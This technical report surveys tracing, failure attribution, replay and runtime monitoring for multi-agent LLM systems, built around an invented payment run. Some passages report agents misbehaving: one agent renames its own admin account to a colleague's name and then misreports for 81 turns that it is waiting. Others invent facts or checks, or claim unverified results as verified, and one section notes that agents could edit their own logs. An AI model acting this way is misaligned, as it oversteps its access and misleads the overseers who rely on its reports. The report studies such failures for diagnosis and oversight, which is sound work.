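In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* still had the status "Development". Secondary sources disagree about what happened next. Business Tech Navigator reports that the working group released a stable specification in June 2026. Boyu Wang writes that the project moved the conventions to their own repository that month, where they are labelled "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August.

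OpenTelemetry confirms the move in *Moved*, a notice online on 1 December 2026 that directs readers to the new repository, and in its registry, which marks all current generative AI attributes as moved. Neither page mentions a stable release, but neither gives a current status that would rule one out. Boyu Wang's more detailed account is therefore better supported, and Business Tech Navigator may have mistaken the move for a release.

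OpenTelemetry's "graduation" in May 2026 may also have added to the confusion. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry, declared the project as a whole ready for widespread production use, according to *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). This did not make every part of the standard stable. Groves described the conventions for generative AI as still in development that same month.

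Operators can use OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions, but they should store the version number with each trace. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the new name would miss older runs. OpenTelemetry also told developers of existing tools to keep emitting the old version by default and offer the newest as an option. Two agents in the same run can therefore use different versions while both following OpenTelemetry's guidance.

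### Recording inside the framework or at its boundaries

Conventions define what a span should contain, but software has to produce it. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes that some agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents, have recording built in, while others rely on outside tools. Adding recording takes considerable work for each framework, and the code must be updated as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents plans and writes the recording code. Weaver checks the output, and engineers review the plan and the result.

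The alternative is to record from outside the agents, at a gateway, a network connection or the operating system that their requests pass through. Wang, Sun and colleagues compare 16 logging approaches by where they record, what they record and how they capture it. The table applies these criteria to both methods.

| | Inside the framework | At a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Whole runs, model calls and tool calls, sometimes messages between agents | Tool gateways, protocol connections, the operating system |
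| What | Agent and step, inputs and results, tokens and timing, sometimes plans | The requests that were made and their effects on the system, usually with little about the agent behind them |
| How | Wrappers, callbacks and hooks in the running code | Interception, without changes inside the agent software |
| Main weakness | Misses whatever bypasses the instrumented code | Needs extra work to match an action with an agent |

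AgentSight, a research tool, applies the outside method using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. Its probes observe the agent's exchanges with the model at the encryption library and the agent's effects on the system at the kernel. In October, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool, which captures traces from Linux applications without changes to their source code (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Because it is a general tool, it can't be expected to identify which of several agents in one process sent a request.

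In run 41, recording inside the framework would show that the reader agent produced the amount. A gateway outside the container would keep running after the kill at 02:14, and its log could show whether the twelfth payment request went out and whether the payment service replied. The operator needs both methods, but only a few approaches in the survey combine them.

Many records omit agents' reasons, their permissions and the links between agents, and Wang, Sun and colleagues explain why. Software can observe a model call or tool result directly as it happens. It can record permission only if something connects the action with the rule that allowed it, and a reason only if the agent states one. To capture a link between agents, the record must include both ends and who delegated what to whom. One approach in their survey handles delegation and permission together by sending every delegated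 action through a shared gateway.

The survey leaves out industrial documentation and papers that only introduce a tool, unless they give enough technical and empirical detail, so some commercial products may record more than the table suggests.

Logs from different frameworks are also hard to combine. Most approaches use hand-written rules to convert each format into a common one, so a new format needs new rules. FOAP, a prototype in the survey, uses a language model to convert the logs while the agents run. It handles changing formats better, but it converted fewer records successfully when the events were more varied. Even when the fields match, their values can mean different things. For example, "completed" could mean that a task succeeded in one framework, but only that the agent stopped in another.

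### Adding traces and faults to an existing system

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool for teams that don't want to rebuild a working system on a new framework. Developers mark a few places in their existing code, such as the start of a phase or a message between agents, and the tool creates the spans. It creates one span when an agent sends a message and another when the other agent receives it. The tool passes the trace context along with the message and records how the two events are related.

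The tool can also inject faults at the same places. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool call time out, or return a malformed answer from a model. The affected span keeps its position in the tree and gets a label identifying the fault, so developers can compare a normal run with a disturbed one. The tool does not support injecting a well-formed answer with the wrong content, the kind of error the reader made on invoice 7.

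The researchers tested only delays. They gave 30 programming tasks to two systems and ran each task five times without a fault, five times with a one-second delay at the first model call, and five times with a one-second delay in a message between agents. They then calculated the amplification:

amplification = extra running time ÷ injected delay

A value of 1 means that a one-second delay made the whole run one second longer. In a small demonstration with two agents, the mean was 1.05 for the delayed model call and 1.30 for the delayed message. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents design, write and test software together, a one-second delay came with an average of 48.1 seconds of extra running time for the model call and 59.2 seconds for the message.

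The researchers conclude that small disturbances can cascade through a system with many messages, but the result is less certain than it looks. The median amplification in ChatDev was only 13.9 for the model-call fault and 6.6 for the message fault, so a few very slow runs must have raised the means. The message fault had the higher mean but the lower median. The paper doesn't report how much ChatDev's running time varied between fault-free runs, so some of the extra minute may be ordinary variation.

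The tests show that the tool can be attached to an existing system and produce comparable traces, but not that these traces help an engineer find a fault sooner. The tool does not yet compare runs or rank likely causes, so users have to read the traces themselves.

### Volume and sampling

A trace that includes the text of every model call can grow much faster than the run. Each call normally receives the conversation so far, and the attribute for input messages stores all of it. If every step adds *t* tokens and nothing shortens the history, the inputs recorded over *n* steps come to *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 50 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 1.275 million tokens, although the conversation is only 50,000 tokens long. A harness can avoid this repetition by storing each message once and recording a reference to it in later calls. The conventions also let tools shorten messages, but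 that may remove a line an operator needs. Greptime reports that an earlier design, with a separate event for each message, produced so many events in long conversations that they were hard to search.

Many operators of large services save money by keeping only some traces, which is called sampling. In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts, and passes the decision to the other programs through flags in the trace context. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that tools should supply early enough to inform this decision: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. All five describe the request because its outcome is not yet known.

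If the software keeps a random share *p* of traces and a fault occurs in *k* runs, the probability of keeping at least one faulty run is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 10% sample, a fault that occurs in one run has a 90% chance of being missed. It must occur in 29 runs for the operator to have at least a 95% chance of keeping an example. It makes sense to keep every trace for a job that runs once a night and moves money.

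In tail sampling, the software waits until a trace is finished before deciding whether to keep it, so it can keep every trace that contains an error. This works well for crashes. But run 41 has no span with an error status, so a rule that keeps only traces with errors would discard it. The operator would also need a rule that keeps, for example, every trace with an unfinished span or every trace that includes a payment.

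### Private data and records that agents can change

Once an operator turns on content recording, the trace store holds a second copy of whatever the agents handled. In run 41, this would include suppliers' names and bank details. Boyu Wang advises teams to decide in advance where they may capture content, what to filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it.

One way to keep less is to store a hash, a short value computed from the text. llmmas-otel can store one for each message along with a short preview. Two identical messages have the same hash, so an operator can check whether the text that left one agent is the text that reached another. But a hash gives weak protection to short values, because anyone could quickly compute the hashes of, for example, all amounts up to €10,000 and see which one matches.

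An operator also needs to know who could have changed the record. An agent with command-line access may be able to edit or delete log files on its own machine, either on purpose or by accident during a clean-up. The harness can reduce this risk by sending spans straight to another machine, using credentials that let it add entries but not change them. It can also chain the entries by including the previous entry's hash in each one, so that a later edit breaks the chain. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so somebody has to keep the latest hash elsewhere.

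These measures protect an entry after the harness has written it, but they don't ensure that the entry was accurate when written. The agent's name in a span, for example, is whatever the application supplies. If all three agents in run 41 use the same password for the payment service, the service's records can't show which of them made a payment. Separate credentials for each agent would let operators check the name in the span against those records.

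### Why recorded reasoning is incomplete evidence

An operator who has found the misread amount will want to know why the reader misread it. The trace often doesn't contain the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which the operator might take as the explanation. Boyu Wang points out that the conventions don't expose a model's private reasoning. They include a count of the tokens a model used for it, so an operator may learn how long the model reasoned but not what it wrote.

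Even where an agent's written reasoning is available, the agent may leave out whatever influenced its answer or, as in Advani's study, defend a false claim. A reader agent might write "the total is 1.20" without mentioning that it had treated a point as a decimal sign. An operator could then use the reasoning to confirm what the agent did, but not to find the cause.

Some tools try to reconstruct an agent's missing reasoning afterwards. Watson, which appears in the survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues, infers possible reasoning from the agent's recorded inputs and outputs. The result may suggest what to investigate, but the original agent never produced it, so an operator should store it separately from the trace. The operator could get better evidence from a direct test, by giving the invoice-reading agent the same invoice several times with "€1.200,00" and several times with "€1200" and comparing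 the answers.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19). The same minimum applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (Article 26). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

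These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

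Paying suppliers is not on that list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the job in run 41. The Act also leaves largely open what the logs must contain, and sets a detailed minimum only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A high-risk system that makes a similar reading error could therefore have six months of logs that don't include the figure its agent read.

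## How can an operator find the step where a run went wrong?

A complete trace of the invented run 41 contains the step that led to the €1.20 payment, but nothing in the trace marks it. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. This takes people a long time because a trace can have hundreds of steps. It is also hard for software because the steps after an early error often look reasonable given the information the agents had by then.

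### Symptom, decisive step and origin

Someone who asks where a run went wrong may mean one of three steps. The symptom is the step where the failure becomes visible. The decisive step is the one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The origin is the step where the error that caused the failure first occurred.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define the decisive step formally. Take a failed run and imagine that the agent at step *i* had acted correctly and that the run had continued from there. If the imagined run succeeds, step *i* is decisive. Several steps can pass this test, so the definition picks the earliest:

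decisive step = min { *i* : correcting step *i* turns the failure into a success }

The table applies the three terms to the underpaid invoice.

| | Step in run 41 (invented) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The transfer of €1.20 at 02:08:21 | It is the first visible effect that differs from the invoice |
| Decisive step | The reader's model call at 02:07:24 | With the right amount, the payment agent would have sent the right sum |
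| Origin | The same model call | Everything before it was correct |

The origin and the decisive step are the same here, but they can differ. If the coordinator's plan had included the line "all amounts use English notation", the plan would be the origin. A person labelling the run might still call the reader's step decisive, because the reader had the invoice and could have noticed the mismatch. Under the formula, the plan would be decisive only if correcting that line would have been enough to prevent the failure.

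Researchers also use the term "decisive step" in different ways. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes it as the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable. In run 41 that would be the transfer, because somebody could have corrected the amount until then. Knowing that step helps an engineer who wants to add a last check before money leaves, but an engineer who wants to fix the reading error needs to find the reader's step.

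Both definitions work only when one correction is enough. Run 41 needed more than one because the misreading and the kill at 02:14 were separate faults, so strictly, the run as a whole has no decisive step. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for several faults by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the expected result. It would still miss the kill, which was not an agent's step. An operator will usually do better to investigate one wrong result at a time.

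The symptom of a failure can appear far from the step that caused it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run went wrong when the agent renamed its account instead of searching the staff directory. An operator who reads the log backwards from the end has to get through 81 harmless-looking turns to reach that step.

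### The first collections of failed runs

Much of the research builds on two collections from 2025. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, presents one of them, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), with a dataset of over 1,600 traces. MAST sorts failures into 3 categories containing 14 modes, including step repetition, failure to ask for clarification, premature termination and incorrect verification.

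Such labels describe symptoms well, but an engineer can't tell from them where to make a repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues found 44 runs that fitted "incorrect verification", with errors that had five kinds of origin. In 16 runs an agent made a wrong decision, in another 16 an agent invented something, and in 6 one agent passed a corrupted task to others. In run 41 the nearest label would be "no or incomplete verification", which could apply to any of the three agents.

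The other collection is Who&When, a benchmark (a standard test set) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that need web research. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Software assembled the team of agents for 126 "algorithm-generated" runs, which have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 runs, called "hand-crafted", come from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Half of these runs have more than 32 steps.

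Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the logs to language models in three ways. The ranges below cover the four conditions they tested.

| How the model received the log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log at once | 51–55% | 4–14% |
| By binary search, halving the log each time | 30–52% | 7–24% |
| One step at a time | 26–35% | 7–26% |
| Random guess, for comparison | 12–29% | 4–19% |

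*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a headline accuracy of 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. A model given the whole log identified the agent most accurately, but in three of the four conditions it found the step less often than random guessing would. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute this to models' difficulty retrieving details from long texts.

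A high agent score is also easier to achieve than a high step score. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. In run 41 the reader handled 12 invoices, so a method that correctly named the reader would still leave the operator with 12 invoices to check.

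### How the leading methods of 2026 work

More recent methods first rearrange the log so that a model can trace an error to its source. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) does this in four stages.

1. A language model reads the log and divides the run into actions. For most actions it notes what the agent received, what it produced and how it contributed to the result.
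2. The model links two actions only if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way that is connected with the failure. It records what carried over and what went wrong as a result.
3. A critic checks the graph against the log for up to three rounds, and another model corrects any faults.
4. A separate model starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only when the original log confirms that the error came from there, and it stops when no earlier link explains the failure.

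For run 41, this search would start at the transfer and follow the amount "1.20" back to the reader. It would stop there because the invoice had a different amount. The span tree does not contain this link between the transfer and the reader.

An operator can do much the same by hand, looking for the earliest operation whose output contains the wrong value but whose input does not. The trace must include message contents. This method does not help with work that never happened, such as the payment of invoices 13 to 20, because there is no wrong value to follow.

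FALAT, the method from Rafi and colleagues, first has a model describe what a correct run should look like. The model is given the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between, because it might otherwise accept an early mistake that the later steps are consistent with. FALAT then summarises the log at several levels of detail, picks out suspicious steps and labels how they are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it or introduce a new error, and some steps produce results that go unused.

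These labels let FALAT discard errors that had no effect on the final answer. It asks the model whether correcting each of the three best candidates would produce the expected result, and compares the chosen step with its neighbours. In run 41, FALAT would treat the transfer as building on the wrong amount, and so attribute the failure to the reader.

| Method on Who&When | Algorithm-generated: step | Agent | Hand-crafted: step | Agent |
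|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with the whole log at once | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| FALAT, with the best model for each part | 46.0% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 73.0% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The first and last rows come from Bakish and colleagues, who also tested simpler ways of arranging the log. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing any content, raised the step accuracy of the older Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4%. With Opus 5 the gain was only 2.4 percentage points, probably because a stronger model can infer the structure from the ungrouped log. An operator who gives a trace to a cheaper model should therefore group it by agent first.

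Liao and colleagues add a search for loops, in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress and no single wrong value passes from step to step. They report step accuracy 3.45 points above the previous best on the hand-crafted runs and 4.40 points above on the others. There are only 58 hand-crafted runs, so the 3.45-point lead is a difference of two runs, which is too small to justify choosing this method over another.

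*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the type of error and the agent responsible, but not the step. It turns each known error type into a claim, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements in the trajectory." A model then decides whether the whole log supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and names an agent only for claims that the log supports. Checking for the error before naming an agent suits coordination errors, which may not appear in any one agent's log.

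VerifyMAS improved most of the models Qiao and colleagues tried, but the scores remain too low for an operator to rely on its answers. For correct pairs of agent and error type on Who&When, the highest F1 was 7.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the method reports.

### How much the scores tell an operator

Operators don't always need the exact step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, also reports accuracy with a tolerance, so an answer counts as correct if it is within a set number of steps of the label. With a tolerance of three steps, Bakish and colleagues reach 84% on the algorithm-generated runs. But those runs have at most ten steps, and the tolerance accepts up to seven of them. On the longer hand-crafted runs, FALAT came within five steps of the label in 43 to 53% of cases, depending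 on the model. An answer that close would save the operator a lot of reading, but about half the time FALAT sends the operator to the wrong part of the log.

Published scores can also depend heavily on who runs the test. Bakish and colleagues list an earlier method, CHIEF, at 29.3% on the hand-crafted runs with the model DeepSeek V3.2, but Rafi and colleagues got 10.3% when they reran it with the same model. This 19-point difference is much larger than most of the improvements that new methods claim.

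Some test data may reward guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) discusses test sets in which a step's position reveals much of the answer, but adds that this alone doesn't show that the methods lack skill. A model's skill in one setting also may not carry over to another. CoEvo-RSI excludes single-agent runs from its tests because attribution scores on them are already near the maximum. By contrast, in *ReCast* (2026), three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, found the right step in only 11 to 32% of cases when prompted to examine runs from two benchmarks step by step.

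### Where the errors began in 95 failed runs

Benchmark labels don't record how an error spread or whether the agents had a chance to notice it. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied both in 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the MAST collection. They recorded 38 details about each run, including where the error began, how it spread, any evidence against it and how the agents responded.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. No human repeated the annotation, so the researchers do not know how often a person would have agreed. They did compare the results with the human labels in Who&When, which they had not used during annotation. The step Claude marked as the origin of the failure matched the labelled decisive step in 40 of 88 runs and was within one step of it in 52.

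In 37 runs the origin came before the labelled error, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. In 11 runs it came later. The researchers checked those 11 by hand and found that in most, the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different fault had caused the failure. The comparison makes it less likely that Claude chose origins at random, but it doesn't test the other details in the records.

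In the Who&When runs, the median origin of a failure was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run's length. In a 100-step run, that would put a typical origin near step 18 and the symptom about 67 steps later. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found a similar pattern of early errors and late symptoms.

In 42% of the origins, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent invented a fact, a result or a check. Some agents passed a placeholder to a tool where a real password or file path belonged, and the tool reported success. The error in run 41 would belong to the 11% in which an agent misread or ignored something it had received.

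In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. The trace of run 41 also contained evidence against the error, because the reader's input included the invoice that contradicts the €1.20.

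The 88% comes from a sample of only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. A run in which an agent noticed and corrected an error would often have succeeded, and so been left out of the sample. The 72% is more useful to an operator because it means the evidence needed for a diagnosis is often already in the trace. Searching for statements that contradict the final result may be quicker than judging each step in turn.

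Noticing a problem didn't help the agents much either. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the wrong information that had caused the problem.

The study provides little evidence about runs like number 41 that move money, because in 92 of the 95 runs, no action changed a shared or outside system.

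### When the harness produced the answer

Wang, Wen and colleagues repeatedly found the same ending in the Magentic-One runs they studied. The model provider's content filter, which blocks text it classes as unacceptable, rejected a request from the orchestrator and returned an error. The experiment's script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

A text-matching script searched all 184 original logs for this crash, so the result doesn't depend on Claude. The crash appeared in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the algorithm-generated ones. In 25 of the 26 runs, the harness then issued its own answer.

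For 21 of those 25 runs, the benchmark labels an agent other than the orchestrator as responsible, most often the web-browsing agent. The label may still be defensible, because that agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But a method can score well by naming the browsing agent as the cause of failure in a run that the provider's filter ended. This affects all the accuracy figures for hand-crafted runs, since nearly half of those runs ended this way.

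Operators can avoid the same confusion by first checking how a run ended. In run 41, a method that had to attribute the eight unpaid invoices to an agent would probably select the coordinator or the payment agent, but the hosting platform's log would show that neither was at fault.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Attributing a failure to a step is a claim about what would have happened if that step had been different. FALAT and the method of Liao and colleagues check this claim by asking a language model to judge it. Counterfactual repair tests it more directly. The harness reruns the work from a changed step, and the operator sees whether the outcome changes.

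Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample*, built a tool called SymTrace for such tests.

1. During the original run, SymTrace records every request to a model or tool, the result and the order of events.
2. For a replay, it restarts the system with the same task and starting state. Before the chosen step, it checks each request against the record and returns the recorded result. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops.
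3. At the chosen step, it makes the change and lets the models and tools run live again.

Everything the agents saw before the change is therefore the same as in the original run. The method requires recording complete inputs and results, not just spans and their times.

Luan and colleagues ran three agent frameworks on 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Three human annotators then marked the earliest step in each failed run at which a repair was possible. Even after training on shared guidance, all three chose the same step in only 74% of the runs. A failed run can have more than one defensible answer, so software that attributes failures to steps may never perfectly match a single set of labels.

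In a first test without repairs, a full rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and a replay did so 81% of the time. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, which adds some uncertainty. In most cases only two or three steps came before the chosen one, so the replay had little to hold constant. When it could reuse at least nine steps, its advantage over a full rerun rose to about 26 percentage points.

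Replay can't control what happens after the chosen step. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because it had received too many requests. An operator also has to isolate or reset any outside system before a replay, because replaying run 41 against the live payment service, for example, could pay a supplier again.

### Why a successful rerun may be luck

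When an operator changes a prompt and reruns a failed job, the new run may succeed simply because it took another path and avoided the error. Researchers call this resampling, and the operator may mistake it for evidence that the change worked.

Luan and colleagues tested three repair methods that restart the whole task, with up to three attempts for each of the 536 failures. Rerunning the task without guidance fixed 6.9% of the failures, more than rerunning it after the system reflected on its failed answer (4.3%) or with advice from a separate critic (3.7%).

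Successful runs could also fail when repeated. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same configuration. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, even though the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.

In one case, a rerun passed the benchmark without fixing the original problem, so a program that checked only the answer would count it as a repair. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the data. Under two of the repair methods, the agents reported that they could not determine the answer. In the plain rerun, they gave the correct answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns.

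Simple arithmetic shows how easily chance can mislead. If an unchanged step succeeds with probability *q*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Suppose the reader in run 41 would read "€1.200,00" correctly one time in five. If an operator adds an instruction that has no effect and reruns the step up to three times, there is still a 49% chance of a correct reading. To test the instruction fairly, the operator can restore the reader's input from just before the error and run the step, say, 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it. If 19 readings are correct with the instruction and 4 without it, the operator has good evidence that the instruction helps.

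*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) builds on the same idea. It resamples a single step many times, measures how the distribution of final outcomes shifts, and divides responsibility among steps that interact. Its tests used artificial cases with known answers, so its accuracy on real runs has not yet been shown.

Luan and colleagues also tried repairs at a single step, with one attempt each. They used rules and a language model to find a suspicious step, then gave the agent an instruction that matched the symptom. This repaired 20.1% of the failures. Intervening at a random step repaired 3.7%, and intervening at the last step repaired 1.3%, which suggests that intervening where a failure appears seldom helps.

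Only the suspicious-step method received guidance about the symptom, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of better instructions. It also used only one model, and about 80% of the failures remained.

A successful repair does not prove that the failure began at the repaired step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis when it leads to an effective intervention, and acknowledges that the diagnosed cause may not be the earliest one. In run 41, a check just before the transfer could stop the underpayment without correcting the reader's error.

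Some tasks allow an exact test that needs no new model calls. *Structural Baselines Matter* uses a benchmark that scores an agent by the final state of a database. Its test replays the agent's changes and finds the earliest one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. If no such change exists, the agent must have left something out, and the test labels the point where the agent gave up. For the underpaid invoice, such a test would point to the transfer, where the damage became permanent. The operator would still have to look further back for the cause.

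### Repairing a run without starting again

Returning a failed run to an earlier state can discard a good deal of correct work and may not remove the fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault began would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

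*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the valid results and repairs the rest while the system is running. The method first lists what each part of the task should produce and the conditions each result must meet. It connects these parts in a graph that records which later work depends on which result. As results arrive, it checks them with fixed rules where possible and with a language model where the condition depends on meaning.

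In one example, agents plan a trip for a family of five with a budget of $3,000 and choose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each choice is valid on its own, but together they exceed the budget by $600. Dittany keeps the route and the transport, which leaves $2,280 for lodging. None of the lodging found so far meets that limit and suits the family, so choosing again from the same list wouldn't help. Dittany adds a new search, finds lodging for $1,980 and checks the revised total of $2,700.

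The repair is smaller when an action already has the inputs it needs. For example, if an agent returns a list of hotels that breaks off halfway, Dittany can repeat only that action.

Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks in 30 applications. Task accuracy rose from 58.0% without repair to 84.8% with Dittany, while the strongest of four rival methods reached 63.5%. Dittany used about 18% more tokens than the systems without repair. It found 79% of the failures, and 88% of the failures it reported were real. None of the four rivals simply reran the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain rerunning alone could have produced.

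In run 41, a similar system could require the amount to match the invoice before the payment agent acts. If they didn't match, it would repeat only the reader's step on invoice 7 and keep the other invoices' amounts. But if a language model did the matching, it might also read "€1.200,00" as €1.20 and accept the error. A fixed rule that handles both notations, or compares the amount with the original purchase order, would be safer.

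## How can a warning reach a person in time to act?

A warning during a run could prevent damage, but the operator may have very little time to act on it. In the invented run 41, the reader agent finished misreading invoice 7 at 02:07:51, and the payment agent sent the €1.20 at 02:08:21. No operator could wake up, read an alert and step in within 30 seconds. A warning would help only if the harness also held the payment until somebody had looked at it.

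### Signs that the harness can count

A harness can detect some problems without interpreting what the agents write. It can count repeated calls, compare the number of tokens used with the number of new sources found, and check whether the run produced a final output. In run 41, comparing the 20 invoices with the 11 recorded payments would have shown that the message "run complete" was wrong.

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (June 2026) tested such signs on a question-answering system with three agents. An orchestrator chooses each action, a search agent finds and summarises sources, and an execution agent works on files and calculations. The researchers define wasted computation as the tokens, tool calls, computing attempts and time spent on runs that don't produce a usable answer backed by evidence. They distinguish five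 classes of failure.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Signs in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | Code or calculations fail | A high share of tool errors, several errors in a row, timeouts |
| Orchestration loop | The orchestrator keeps choosing the same actions | One call repeated, or two calls alternating |
| Evidence failure | The answer lacks support | No recorded evidence, or no citations |
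| No final answer | The run stops or reaches its step limit | No usable final response |
| Cost waste | Spending continues without progress | Rising token use with few new web addresses or facts |

The harness finds loops by reducing each action to a standard form and checking for repeats. In one run, the orchestrator repeated a search about a poem by Audre Lorde and then kept reopening the same web pages. Every call succeeded, but the run used 11,749 tokens without making progress.

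The researchers ran the system on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks require web searches, files and calculations. They limited each run to eight orchestrator steps and eight tool calls. The system produced a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in 67. Of the failed runs, 56 had triggered at least one warning, and on average those 56 runs used 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning.

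Stopping those runs at the first warning would have saved these tokens, but the same rule would also have stopped good runs. By the study's counts, 83 runs triggered warnings, including 27 of the 98 runs with usable answers. In one of those 27, the execution agent failed three times in a row, yet the recorded evidence supported most of the final answer. The researchers recommend treating a warning as a chance to intervene, not as an automatic stop.

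A "usable" answer could also be wrong. A language model checked 30 of these answers against the reference answers and marked only 12 correct. The signs in the table are good for spotting a stuck system, but they don't reliably reveal one that finishes smoothly with a wrong answer, as the reader agent did on invoice 7.

In a small pilot, the harness used warnings to change the agents' behaviour. After a loop it made them search differently, and after an evidence warning it made them open a source before answering. Eight of ten runs produced a usable answer, compared with 53 of 86 in the main test at the same level of difficulty. Only one of the two failures had triggered a warning, so the pilot can't show whether the new rules reduce waste.

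*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses an older statistical method, the cumulative sum, which also needs no language model. The software scores how surprising each new measurement is and keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + surprise − allowance)

A monitor can keep a running total of how unusual the steps in a run are and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Several slightly odd steps can together trigger an alarm, while ordinary steps lower the total.

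The same paper proposes a rule that every figure an agent asserts must come from a tool result it received. This rule could catch the error in invoice 7, but only if the harness compares complete numbers and knows which notation the invoice uses. A simple text search would accept the wrong amount, because the characters "1.20" appear inside "1.200,00".

### Detectors that learn what a normal run looks like

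Nobody can write a rule for every unusual path through a task. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on traces from a stock-market assistant with three agents and a research-writing assistant with nine. They described each trace by 16 features, including token use, duration and number of steps. They labelled a trace anomalous if it left the path experts expected, contained an error, or called any agent or tool more than once.

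The best detector learned from traces labelled as normal or abnormal, and was right on 98% of the stock-market traces and 95% of the research traces. Another learned only from normal traces, which are easier to collect, and was right on 96% and 90%, respectively.

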